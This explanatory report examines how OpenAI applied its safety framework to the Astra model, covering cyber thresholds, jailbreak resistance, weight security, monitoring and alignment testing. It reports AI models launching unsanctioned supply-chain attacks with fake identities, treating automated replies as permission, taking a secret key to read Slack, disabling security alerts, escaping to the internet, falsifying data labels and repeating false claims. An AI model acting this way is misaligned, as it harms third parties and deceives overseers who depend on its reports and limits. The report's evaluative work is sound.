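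Further training is the only one of the five that acts directly on sandbagging. If testers have examples of a task done well, they can train the model on them, which may draw out an ability it was hiding. As with ordinary under-elicitation, Barnett and Thiergart expect this to fail for abilities beyond those of the people supplying the examples. Where this training doesn't work, testers rely on monitors or on the model's good behaviour.

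Outside testers bring different methods and have less reason to want a model released. AISI's hacking exercises, for instance, revealed behaviour in Astra that OpenAI's tests with planted targets had not. But outside testers' access is often poor. Apollo had three days with Astra and could read its reasoning on only two of them. AISI did not have time to finish testing how well monitors work when Astra acts as an agent. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), one outside evaluator declined to give any assessment of a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the test. Declining was honest, but it means the company has to decide whether to release the model without that evaluator's assessment.

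An outside evaluator's independence can also be limited. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR says that it changed no conclusions as a result, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked any that depended on confidential information. METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

Repeated tests after release can catch abilities that emerge with better scaffolds or new uses, and a company that monitors real use sees far more cases than any test could include. The company can then add safeguards or withdraw the model. It loses that option if it has published the weights or someone has stolen them, because people can keep improving their own copies.

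## What happened when models crossed the thresholds?

Before Astra, companies had treated at least three models as having crossed a threshold because they suspected, though nobody had shown, that the models could do what the thresholds describe. OpenAI concluded that Astra did have the ability, at a level where the company's plan calls for a halt in development. Astra is therefore the best test so far of what a company does when following its plan would hurt its business.

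### The earlier crossings

The first case was Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released on 22 May 2025 with a set of protections called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3). Anthropic's policy at the time required these protections for any model that could significantly help someone with a basic technical background make a weapon of mass destruction. Anthropic could no longer rule out that the model had reached this threshold, though it had not determined that it had. Automated classifiers blocked help with such weapons, and tighter security made the model's weights harder to steal. Anthropic did not announce any delay to the release.

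Two months later, OpenAI rated ChatGPT agent "High" in biology, also as a precaution. It had prepared for this in June 2025, as its models approached the threshold, by setting out plans for stronger safeguards, more testing, work with outside experts and extra security, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI did not announce a delay either.

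In cybersecurity, OpenAI first treated a model as "High" in February 2026, again as a precaution. The model was GPT-5.3-Codex, which is designed for programming, and OpenAI published the rating when it launched the model. OpenAI combined trained refusals with automated classifiers and a search for suspicious accounts, and says it has strengthened these safeguards with each launch since.

Anthropic's latest policy has separate thresholds for known weapons (CB-1) and new weapons. The biology results of February 2026 did not settle whether Anthropic's models had reached CB-1, so the company kept the stricter protections as a precaution and continued releasing models.

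In all these cases, the threshold affected which protections a model had but had little visible effect on when the company released it. The plans may have worked as their designers hoped, with companies using the advance warning to prepare their safeguards. Or the thresholds may have required only measures the companies could already manage. The launches fit both explanations. A "Critical" model would be a harder test, because OpenAI's plan requires protections while the company is still developing the model.

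### Astra in August

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI made its main decisions about Astra while still dealing with the break-in, so the effects of the two are hard to separate.

On the night of 6 August, after several days of internal tests and advice from experts, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capability in Astra. It announced this the next day. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and let the rest continue. The requirements included isolated test environments, limited access to networks and tools, and better protection of the weights. OpenAI also began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training and testing.

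According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, a White House official said OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration that it planned to delay Astra's release. Axios thought this could be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing one of its own models because of cyber risks.

On 18 August, OpenAI gave a fuller account of what it had stopped. Immediately after the Hugging Face break-in, it had paused the use of its frontier models in research whenever a run could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It soon restored a limited and more secure way to run code, and then decided case by case what could resume. thezvi counted three further pauses:

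- OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for doing tasks well, on its latest models intended for release. This lasted two weeks and affected some of Astra's training.
- It stopped Astra work that fell short of the new security requirements. On 18 August a "significant number" of these workloads were still paused, and OpenAI was moving safety and alignment work to the new environments first.
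- It held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run, which was for a future version of Astra, until it had more evidence of alignment.

OpenAI gave no start date for the two-week pause. But if it was over by 18 August, it must have begun by 4 August, at least two days before the company reached its conclusion about Astra, so the threshold cannot have caused it. Axios also reports that OpenAI staff told a security conference earlier that week that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security".

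OpenAI's explanations seem to conflict. It told reporters on 18 August that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Two weeks later, a spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that Astra was late because "everything was paused after Hugging Face" and OpenAI then took extra time to make the launch safe. Both statements can be true if the break-in caused the pause but OpenAI was already considering some of the safeguards.

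In remarks that thezvi quotes from the journalist Alex Heath, Altman gave another reason, saying that OpenAI was slowing its training because unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment". Misalignment is about what models tend to do, which is different from the capabilities that the framework's thresholds cover.

thezvi judged that the slowdown was less than a full pause but more than just talk, because it delayed both Astra and its likely successor. He added that outsiders could not tell how much it hurt OpenAI or how much of it the company would have had to do anyway. He also quoted Joshua Saxe, who thought OpenAI paused out of self-interest, since models that keep hacking their way out of containers are a security and legal liability. thezvi partly agreed but still gave OpenAI some credit. If self-interest was the main motive, the episode is weaker evidence of what the company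 would do when safety and profit conflict.

The largest run restarted on 28 August. OpenAI says that it first put new safety and security requirements in place for the run, and that it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

### The evidence for the designation

On 1 September OpenAI designated Astra "Critical" in cybersecurity, changing its assessment from "cannot rule out" to "we now believe". A model reaches that level if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal.

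The most striking score, Astra's 100% on ExploitBench, was also one of the least informative. ExploitBench contains 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, and a model gets full marks for a flaw if any of its five attempts gains complete control of the program. Astra got 100% even at the lowest reasoning setting tested. OpenAI suspected contamination, meaning that the model had learned about some of these flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw the testers had supplied, then successfully exploited a different published flaw that it recalled. The result does not show that Astra could attack software whose flaws nobody has published, although an attacker might not care which flaw works.

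OpenAI therefore built a replacement from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public after the end of Astra's training data. Astra gained control far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, while writing much less. It also found and used two previously unknown flaws, which it could not have memorised. These results are much better evidence of skill, but the set is small and covers only one piece of software, so it cannot show that Astra meets the definition's requirement of "many" systems.

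Expert-led tests came closer to the threshold. OpenAI's specialists gave Astra a goal, source code, ordinary research tools and up to 64 copies of itself to share the work. The specialists supervised for safety and checked the results, but could not suggest ideas or steer the research.

| Target | Outcome | Time |
|---|---|---|
| A browser build without some of its normal protections | Astra took control and escaped the browser's sandbox | 29 hours |
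| The official release of the same browser | Astra adapted its attack and succeeded again | 12 more hours |
| A hardened operating system | Astra went from an ordinary user's rights to full control | Within 12 hours |

The specialists discovered only after the first browser attack that the build lacked some protections. Without the second attempt, the result would have overstated what Astra could do against the browser people use.

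Irregular, a company that tests AI systems for hacking ability, found a similar improvement but a clearer limit. In its tests on real software and hardware, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Astra's successes included attacks on browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and neither model solved any of the seven challenges in its "Elite" category. On ten longer attack scenarios, Astra solved nine at least once and succeeded in 59% of all attempts.

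OpenAI does not explain why Irregular's finding differs from its own result against the official browser. The two teams may have meant different things by "hardened", or OpenAI may have given the model more time and computing power. OpenAI's summary of the threshold is also looser than the definition. The summary says Astra can exploit "many well-protected systems", while the definition refers to critical ones. A widely used browser is well protected and its failure could do great harm, but the browser and operating system results do not directly show that Astra could break into, say, the controls of a power station.

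The evidence shows a large improvement and a few successes against difficult targets, but it is still somewhat unclear how many critical systems Astra could break into on its own. OpenAI had to judge whether this was enough to meet the threshold. It was probably right to say yes, because the successful attacks needed almost no human help and wrongly saying no would be much more dangerous than wrongly saying yes.

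OpenAI also gave Astra 22 challenges based on the kinds of software that run code, read files and control network traffic in its own systems. Astra broke 10 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol broke one. OpenAI says its security does not depend on this software alone, since other barriers surround it. Even so, Astra's success on nearly half the challenges is a reason to strengthen protections before training continues, because a model can pose a risk inside the company even if the company never releases it.

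### The release

OpenAI released Astra broadly on 3 September, two days after the designation, with its cyber safeguards in place. It limited the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. According to Fortune, that group includes the American government and companies in OpenAI's trusted access programme, though OpenAI declined to name the companies. OpenAI planned to extend this access through Daybreak Blue, a scheme for verified defenders.

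Under ordinary access, Astra completed 2.4% of requests to build a working demonstration of a software flaw in OpenAI's tests, compared with 92% under Daybreak Blue. Defenders use such demonstrations to decide which flaws to fix first, so the restriction also blocks some useful work. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reports that OpenAI acknowledged this drawback.

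The formal decision followed the framework's procedure. Staff compiled an internal Safeguards Report, the Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership determined that the safeguards were sufficient for a public launch. It is less clear who supported that process. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, adds that OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. The framework gives the duty to advise to the Safety Advisory Group, so the formal procedure could continue without a preparedness team, but the group would still need people to run the tests and write the reports.

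### Did OpenAI follow the halt rule?

The framework requires OpenAI to halt further development of a "Critical" model until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. Fortune and Axios presented the slowdown as required by the framework. OpenAI's account matches a different rule, the duty to minimise risk during development, which allows work to continue once the protections are good enough. OpenAI writes in the system card that, given Astra's abilities, the framework "requires safeguards even for internal deployment", and it describes pausing work that lacked them.

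Whether OpenAI also followed the halt rule depends on when the rule began to apply and whether the 1 September announcement specified a standard.

| When the rule began to apply | If the announcement specified a standard | If it did not |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August, when OpenAI could not rule out the level | OpenAI should have halted Astra's development for 25 days, but stopped only part of it | OpenAI should have halted on 7 August and stayed halted |
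| 1 September, when OpenAI confirmed the level | The rule required no halt | OpenAI should have halted on 1 September, but released the model two days later |

OpenAI can make a reasonable case for the later date. The rule applies to models that have the "Critical" ability, and in August the company did not yet know that Astra had it. A separate passage in OpenAI's framework covers models that are "forecasted to reach" that level and requires extra safeguards during their development. OpenAI began adding these on 7 August. If doubt alone triggered a full halt, companies would also have a reason to keep their doubts to themselves.

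The case for the earlier date is that OpenAI had acted on doubt before, when it rated ChatGPT agent "High" as a precaution, and caution matters at least as much at a more dangerous level. Also, if a halt begins only when the company confirms the designation, the company can finish its preparations, publish its standard and confirm the designation on the same day, so that the halt never takes effect, which is close to what happened with Astra.

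The largest training run was for a future version of Astra, so it was arguably further development of a model that might already be "Critical". OpenAI restarted the run on 28 August, four days before it published what safeguards for such models had to achieve. OpenAI says that the requirements for the run were in place by then, and the framework does not oblige it to publish them first. But outsiders cannot check whether those requirements amounted to a Critical standard.

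### Was there a Critical standard?

Three of OpenAI's publications contain what might count as a real requirement. On 7 August it listed stricter security controls and paused work that did not meet them. This affected people's work, but it mainly concerned security and monitoring inside the company. On 1 September OpenAI went further, under the heading "Safeguards required for critical capabilities". The safeguards must robustly prevent malicious users from developing attacks on hardened systems, and must rapidly detect and contain dangerous actions that the model takes against its instructions. The model itself must also meet "a very high standard for alignment".

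This is the closest OpenAI came to specifying a Critical standard. It identifies the two main dangers and applies the second to development as well as release. But it gives no measure of "robustly", "rapidly" or "very high", and no list of controls that a "Critical" model must have. The framework's security standard for "High" models is more specific, requiring multi-factor authentication, approval by several people for changes to critical infrastructure, staff on call around the clock and regular outside audits.

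On the day of release, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) and the longer system card described the company's safeguards for Astra. OpenAI encrypted saved versions of the model and restricted access to them, monitored the model's full reasoning and actions, and required it to pass alignment tests before wider internal use. Staff could use Astra only in a restricted way at first. These measures are concrete enough to serve as a standard, but OpenAI presented them only as protections for Astra and did not promise to require them for later models. The internal Safeguards Report, which OpenAI keeps private, may contain a more exact standard.

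On the most generous reading, OpenAI broke no rule because it specified a standard on the day it confirmed the designation. The other readings in the table all imply that it should have stopped more than it did. The generous reading is defensible, since the framework never defines "specified", but it leaves the halt rule with almost no effect. A less careful developer could have satisfied the rule with a few general sentences on the same day and carried on.

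OpenAI said in April 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached "Critical", but it did not do so. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out at the time that the company had not yet worked out how it would respond to such a model. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI still described the update as future work and wrote that recent progress called for an approach extending beyond the framework. When it announced the designation two weeks later, its link to the framework still led to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the page that introduced the 2025 version.

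OpenAI had known since 2025 that the "Critical" standard was missing. It could fairly say that Astra's abilities improved faster than it had foreseen, and it reported basing its August conclusion on results from only "the past few days", which explains why it had no finished revision that month. But it could have added a one-page standard without rewriting the rest of the framework. The Safety Advisory Group reviews changes to the framework, so it would have reviewed the new requirements, a step that a blog post does not have to go through.

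### What the plan changed

The main decisions of August and September can be matched to the reasons OpenAI gave for them.

| Decision | Main reason | Did the framework require it? |
|---|---|---|
| Two-week pause in reinforcement learning | The Hugging Face break-in | No, since it began before the finding about Astra |
| Monitoring of all training and tests that use tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol | The break-in and rapid progress | Partly, since "High" cyber models need safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use |
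| Pause of Astra work below the new security requirements, and monitoring of all Astra's tool use | Astra might be "Critical" | Yes, though OpenAI chose the details |
| Hold on the largest training run until 28 August | Security, and too little evidence of alignment | Unclear, since the run was for a future model |
| Limited access to advanced hacking abilities | The "Critical" designation | Yes, in the sense that the risk had to be low enough for release |

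The clearest effect of the threshold was a change in monitoring. After the break-in, OpenAI monitored training runs and tests that used tools. On 7 August, because Astra might be "Critical", it extended this to everything else Astra did with tools. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the cost of the computing it covers, an expense it might not have accepted without the finding. The threshold also gave OpenAI a reason to announce the danger before release, and gave journalists a published rule to judge its response by.

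The framework had less influence on how long OpenAI paused. The company chose the two-week length, decided what evidence would be enough to restart the largest run, and set the requirements that the run had to meet. If Altman's explanation is right, the most expensive decisions also depended on signs of misalignment, for which the framework has no threshold. OpenAI might have released a model with the same hacking ability sooner if it had shown no such signs, and might still have paused over a less able model that behaved worse.

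Anthropic's handling of Mythos, its most capable hacking model, supports the view that companies can act without a threshold. Anthropic's current policy does not list cyberattacks among the dangers it covers. Yet in June 2026, when the company released a safer version of Mythos, its head of product management for research told Axios that it was being "deliberately more conservative". Such caution depends on who runs the company and how it sees its interests at the time. A written threshold can make caution more likely, but the Astra case suggests it does so mainly when the company has already decided what the threshold requires.

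## Does anyone know how to make a highly capable system safe?

No developer has shown publicly that it can make a highly capable AI system safe, though some parts of the problem are much further along than others. OpenAI could no longer argue that Astra was too weak to do severe harm, so its case for releasing the model rested on refusals, monitors, security and alignment training. To judge a case like that, we need to answer four questions:

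1. Can the developer stop people from misusing the model?
2. Can it prevent anyone from stealing the weights?
3. Can it train the model not to act against people's intentions?
4. Can it verify that the training worked?

The answers depend on one another. Someone who steals a model's weights can train it to stop refusing harmful requests, and a developer that can't check whether its alignment training worked doesn't know how much it needs its other protections.

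### Stopping misuse

The usual way to misuse a model is a jailbreak, a prompt written to get help that the model would normally refuse. In OpenAI's test of cybersecurity jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had other AI models write the prompts specifically to defeat its older models, so both models would fail far less often in ordinary use, and Astra's lead over Sol might be smaller on attacks written to defeat Astra. Half the prompts came from an attacker model that OpenAI had not used to produce training data, so the test partly measures whether Astra can resist unfamiliar attacks.

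Refusing 91.5% of attacks is less protective than it sounds if an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt has an independent 8.5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten gets past the refusals is 1 − 0.915<sup>10</sup>, or about 59%. (This matches Sol's refusal rate by coincidence.) The last column of the table adds a hypothetical classifier that independently blocks 90% of the attacks the refusals miss.

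| Attempts | At least one success, refusals only | With the invented classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.5% | 0.9% |
| 3 | 23% | 2.5% |
| 10 | 59% | 8% |
| 100 | Almost 100% | 57% |

Real attempts are not independent. If some prompts always work and the rest never do, sending the same prompt ten times is no better than sending it once. An attacker who learns from each refusal can succeed more often than the table shows, and a prompt that works once may work for many other requests. A disguised request that gets past the refusals may also fool the classifier, so a second layer probably adds less protection than the last column shows.

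OpenAI also tests Astra against attackers that change their approach during a conversation. A model passes only if it never gives harmful help in a set number of attempts. Astra did better than earlier models, but the test gets harder as the number of attempts grows. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems against attacks, found a similar improvement against prompt injection, in which a web page or document contains instructions meant to hijack the model. With 15 attempts per scenario, attackers succeeded 8.5% of the time against Astra and 27% of the time against Sol.

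The other layers help most by limiting how many times someone can try. OpenAI makes Astra refuse a wider range of requests from accounts it considers high risk, and its monitors can examine several conversations from those accounts together. If the company bans an account after three suspicious attempts, the attacker stays near the top of the table unless they can easily open new accounts.

Tests of other developers' models provide similar evidence. In December 2025, AISI published a report on two years of testing, which Britain's Department for Science, Innovation & Technology summarised in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. AISI's testers found a way around the safeguards of every system they tried. But the time they needed to find a universal jailbreak, a general method of getting around a model's rules, rose from minutes to several hours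 between generations, roughly a 40-fold increase. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* adds that the quality of protection varied widely.

If bypassing a model's safeguards takes several hours of expert work, most casual users will give up, but a criminal group that expects to gain a lot will not. Developers can therefore prevent most misuse of models they run themselves and make the rest slower and riskier for the attacker, but none has shown that it can stop a skilled attacker who keeps trying.

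### Keeping the weights from thieves

All of those protections depend on the company running the model. Someone with a stolen copy could remove the refusals through further training and use the model without being monitored. The company has to guard against theft by outside hackers, its own staff and the model itself, which may have access to the company's systems.

Little public evidence shows how well OpenAI's encryption and access controls would withstand a serious attempt at theft, but AISI's newest cyber range, Zero Energy, provides some indirect evidence. It simulates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that AISI built it with a security firm and left no planned route for an attacker. The models were connected to the network without login details and had to gain administrative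 control of the research systems.

GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. A typical successful run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. According to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, AISI had planned to use the range for several months, but the models solved it the first time AISI tried them.

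This does not show that the models could steal a frontier developer's weights. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards, and nobody was watching the network or responding to the attack, whereas a developer's security staff should be doing both. AISI had also disabled one of Windows' main protections for technical reasons, and a router fault let the models skip part of the intended route. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned against concluding that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team.

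The low cost is still worrying, because at $168 a run an attacker could try a hundred companies for about $17,000. The attacker would need a comparably skilled model without safeguards, but could get one by stealing a developer's weights, so one theft could make the next easier. The NCSC also said that risk assessments from 2025 or earlier are probably out of date, which would include a developer's assessment of its own security.

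A model might also try to copy its own weights out of the company. OpenAI tested this in a reconstruction of its systems by telling Astra to do a normal coding task while secretly carrying out an act of sabotage, such as transferring protected weights. A specialised monitor that saw Astra's full reasoning and actions caught almost all successful sabotage. The monitoring system OpenAI uses in practice sometimes rated an incident too low to page the security team. Because Astra was following instructions, these tests measure how well it can steal weights unnoticed, not how likely it is to try on its own.

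Developers can probably stop ordinary criminals from stealing their models' weights. There is much less reason to think they can stop a government with its own specialists, and Anthropic has said it doubts any company could stop the best-equipped governments on its own.

### Training a model to stay within its limits

OpenAI calls alignment its "primary lever" for preventing harmful behaviour by the model itself. Its alignment training includes choosing the text for the earliest stage of training, giving the model worked examples of how the company's rules apply in real situations, and penalising cheating and unauthorised actions during reinforcement learning. Astra did better than Sol on all of OpenAI's tests in this table but worse on AISI's.

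| What the model did | Tester | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked planted targets outside its hacking task | OpenAI | 56% | 0% |
| Followed improper instructions from a message board | OpenAI | 52% | 0% |
| Tried to get around an automated reviewer's refusal | OpenAI | 5% | 0% |
| Worked around an access warning | OpenAI | 64% | 19% |
| Caused an unintended outcome in simulated office work | OpenAI | 8% | 3% |
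| Completed an attack on outside software | AISI | 6.3% | 29.2% |

OpenAI planted decoy targets, called honeypots, that each held a second copy of the answer to a very hard hacking problem. A model that could not solve the problem honestly could attack the honeypot instead. The problems came from the test that OpenAI's agents were taking when they broke into Hugging Face. Astra never attacked a honeypot, although it solved the assigned problem only 1.3% of the time.

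A supply-chain attack puts malicious code into software that other people will install. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that Astra, without being asked, created fake identities to deceive software developers, used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews, and added malicious code to open-source projects. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, Sol in 6.3%, and the older GPT-5.5 in none. AISI's earlier count, in OpenAI's system card, was 12%, so the exact rate is uncertain, though both counts found such attacks.

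The two tests differed in several ways that could explain the results. OpenAI's targets were part of the testing system, so attacking them was a form of cheating, which the company penalises in training. AISI's targets were simulated open-source projects on the internet. The model appeared to have internet access by accident, and earlier attempts at its task had failed. Astra may have learned not to interfere with a test without learning not to attack other people's software.

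Clearer instructions made completed attacks rare, but unclear instructions cannot fully explain the difference between the two tests, because OpenAI's honeypot test did not state its limit either.

Astra often asked for permission before attacking, while Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked. It received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated this as approval even after noting in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A human supervisor who answered "no" might have prevented some of the attacks, but a company that runs thousands of agents can't have someone answer every question.

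A difference in ability may also explain part of the gap between Astra and Sol. A supply-chain attack takes many steps, so a less skilled model could be just as inclined to attempt one but complete fewer. If so, Astra's alignment would look better relative to Sol's, but the danger would not be reduced.

All of AISI's attacks took place in a simulation that other AI models produced, with Astra's cyber classifiers off. AISI's main reservation is that Astra may have recognised the simulation. OpenAI's honeypot result has a similar weakness, because Astra often speculated about the test's set-up, mostly about whether its task was deliberately impossible. OpenAI says that tests with a lot of this reasoning can deserve the same caution as tests a model saw in training.

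OpenAI's results improved most on tests that resemble the Hugging Face break-in and less on broader ones. In the replayed coding tasks, for example, serious flags fell by only about half, and Astra searched for passwords and other credentials more often than Sol. In one case, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and it took a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. This may be because OpenAI corrected the failures it knew about more than their common cause. But OpenAI says it did not build training exercises to target the honeypot test, and it created the tests with the automated reviewer and the access warnings after Astra's training had ended. Astra's better results on those two tests are therefore some evidence that it learned a more general lesson.

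### What happened when staff used the models

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained to work on hard problems for a long time. Its persistence gave it more opportunities to do something unwanted, and during limited use inside the company it failed in ways that the tests before deployment had missed. OpenAI paused access, then used the failures to build new tests and improve its training.

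A model can cause such a failure without hostile aims. HeadTopics' *OpenAI、AIのアライメントを測る3つの手法を解説* summarises a case in which a user told an OpenAI agent not to send Slack messages. The agent treated the instruction as covering monitoring notices too, so it disabled the security alerts. It followed the user's words but removed a protection the user had probably not thought about.

On 20 September 2026, a model in training exploited a fault in OpenAI's network settings to get limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. Later that month, the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November instead.

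The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra shows that a test of propensity can stop a release, even though OpenAI's framework has no threshold for propensity. At the beginning of the same month, OpenAI had called Astra its most aligned model to date, but the decision shows that this improvement did not carry over reliably to the next version.

In November, OpenAI wrote that it cannot yet fully rely on alignment during the research stage, so it contains models in sandboxes. Once employees start using a model, it may have access to the internet, Slack, the company's code and other internal systems, so a mistake could do more damage. IT之家 reports that OpenAI depends more on alignment at this stage, together with system protections and live monitoring.

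Anthropic has tried using AI to do some alignment work. It chose ten alignment failures and gave them to automated researchers, which are AI systems that plan and run experiments, and they managed to mitigate the failures. This is promising because it could make fixing known problems much faster. But someone had already found those failures and could tell when a fix worked, so the result is only weak evidence that automated researchers could find failures nobody has noticed.

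### Checking that the training worked

A developer could align a model and still be unable to prove it. In *How we measure alignment*, OpenAI accepts that nobody can put a model in every situation it might encounter, and the company combines three approximate methods.

Fixed tests for known kinds of failure allow comparisons between models but cover only failures that someone has thought of. Monitoring models during training and real use covers far more situations but may reveal a problem only after it has happened. A third method uses AI agents to search for ways to make a model misbehave. These searches have found models using other people's credentials, deleting checks that slowed their work and inventing substitute data without telling the user. They show that a model can behave this way but don't measure how often it does.

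A recent OpenAI study found that models that think a lot about how they will be graded respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. OpenAI had expected such models to behave better in tests. Models with better test scores still tended to do better in real use, so the tests were useful for ranking models, but they gave the wrong rate of misbehaviour. Developers need an accurate rate to know whether a severe failure will happen once in a thousand tasks or once in a million.

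More capable models are also better at detecting invented data or obstacles that seem designed to test them, which makes the tests less realistic to them. A related problem is that Astra's reasoning is already harder to monitor than Sol's. OpenAI says it will not let reasoning become harder to monitor beyond a certain limit, which it has not disclosed, unless it has new ways to show that good behaviour carries over to new situations.

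Four outside organisations, described in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, can check some of the company's work. This should make it harder for OpenAI to overlook or hide a bad result, but the organisations have no method for making a highly capable system safe. AISI says that information from past incidents helps it find related failures, but that how to find failures that never occurred in earlier models remains an urgent open question.

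Verification is the weakest of the four answers. Developers can show that a model fails less often than its predecessor in the situations they test, but not yet how it will behave in situations that differ in important ways. Someone would need to know that before giving a highly capable system much freedom.

### What people conclude from this

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has worked on AI risk since long before the current companies existed, holds that nobody has an adequate method and that developers should not build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Three of its staff, Collman, Rogero and Brewer, criticise the companies' plans in detail in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, speaking for themselves and not for the institute. They reviewed five plans as they stood in early 2025, including the 2023 version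 of OpenAI's, so some details are out of date.

Their main objection is that the plans list foreseeable dangers and guard against each one, but never estimate the total risk. They compare this to crossing a minefield, where a company has to avoid the mines it can detect, get better at detecting them, and find a way to avoid the ones it can't detect yet. They think the plans deal best with the mines companies can already detect and almost entirely ignore the ones they can't.

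They want each company to estimate the chance that it fails to anticipate a dangerous ability, fails to detect it, or cannot protect against it, and then to estimate the total risk that remains. The total matters because it can be high even when each separate risk seems fairly low. As an invented example, suppose a model will develop a dangerous ability, and the company has a 95% chance of having anticipated it, a 90% chance of then detecting it, and an 80% chance of then having adequate protection. The chance that all three go well is only about 68%.

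Collman and colleagues accept that any such numbers would be guesses, but argue that others can criticise a published guess and the company can improve it, as NASA does with its estimates of catastrophic failure. They suspect that companies avoid publishing numbers because an honest estimate would make further development look reckless. That motive is plausible but hard to prove, and companies also have an honest reason to hesitate, since nobody can yet estimate these risks reliably.

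Some newer evidence counts against their critique. They wrote that jailbreak protections tend to collapse within minutes or days of a release and that there was no principled reason to expect this to change. AISI's 40-fold increase shows that developers can make jailbreaks much more difficult, although AISI still found them. The criticism of the plans shows that the companies have not demonstrated a safe method, but it doesn't prove that none could exist. It therefore supports stopping only if the burden of proof is on the developer. MIRI thinks it is, because a mistake with superintelligence could kill everyone.

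Developers don't claim to have solved this problem, but they expect to keep improving their methods by testing models, correcting the failures they find and using AI to help with the research. OpenAI says that safeguards must stay ahead of capabilities and that it will slow or stop work on systems it cannot sufficiently safeguard. An essay on OpenAI's website says that "extreme caution" is needed now and that technical work by one company will not be enough. According to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, OpenAI's leaders wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control over the future.

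Going by these statements, OpenAI agrees with MIRI more than it seems to in public debate, since both think that current methods are insufficient for superintelligence. They disagree about whether a developer can responsibly build more capable models while it looks for better methods. OpenAI thinks that it has to study such models to learn how to make them safe, and that AI's benefits in science and medicine justify continuing. MIRI expects that a developer following this approach would eventually build a model it did not know how to control.

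Other assessments fall between these positions. The second International AI Safety Report, which Bengio and colleagues wrote for governments, describes safeguards that are improving but still fail, and recommends combining several of them. It treats loss of control as a possibility and notes that experts disagree widely about it. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, has independent experts grade companies in its AI Safety Index. In the December 2025 edition, no company scored higher than a D for existential safety, which covers plans for keeping control of systems more capable than people. The low grades mean that the experts did not find a credible plan, but they don't show whether one is possible.

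### Whether success carries over

The argument is mostly about whether a method that works on models whose failures people can survive and correct will also work on models whose failures they can't. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI could still investigate, stop its agents and change its training. If a model gained enough control that people couldn't stop it, they would have no other chance to fix the method.

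Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer's tests miss one serious kind of failure in every new generation of models, and the developer discovers it once the models are in use. If 0.1% of such failures can't be corrected, the developer has about a 1% chance of at least one that can't be corrected over ten generations. If the models are so capable that 20% can't be corrected, the chance is 89%, even though the developer is just as good at testing. Ten generations without a disaster in the first case would not show that the method was good enough for the second.

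Capability usually grows in steps, which is a reason for optimism. If each model is only somewhat more capable than the last, most of what a developer learned from one should still apply to the next, and the developer may see mild versions of a problem before severe ones. Astra's better results on tests that OpenAI built after training give this some support. More capable models might also help by finding flaws faster than people can.

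AI help only works if the developer can trust the AI's research. AISI found no case of Astra sabotaging safety research without being told to, and Astra rarely refused to help with such research. Apollo Research found that Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated study of AI welfare, a large improvement on Sol, which had done so in 36 of 100. Astra sometimes repeated its false claims to a person or withheld a correction. It produced no false labels in another 20,000 runs in which the instructions explained the harm that inaccurate data would do. Even a few false results could matter a great deal if a company used them to decide whether its next model was safe.

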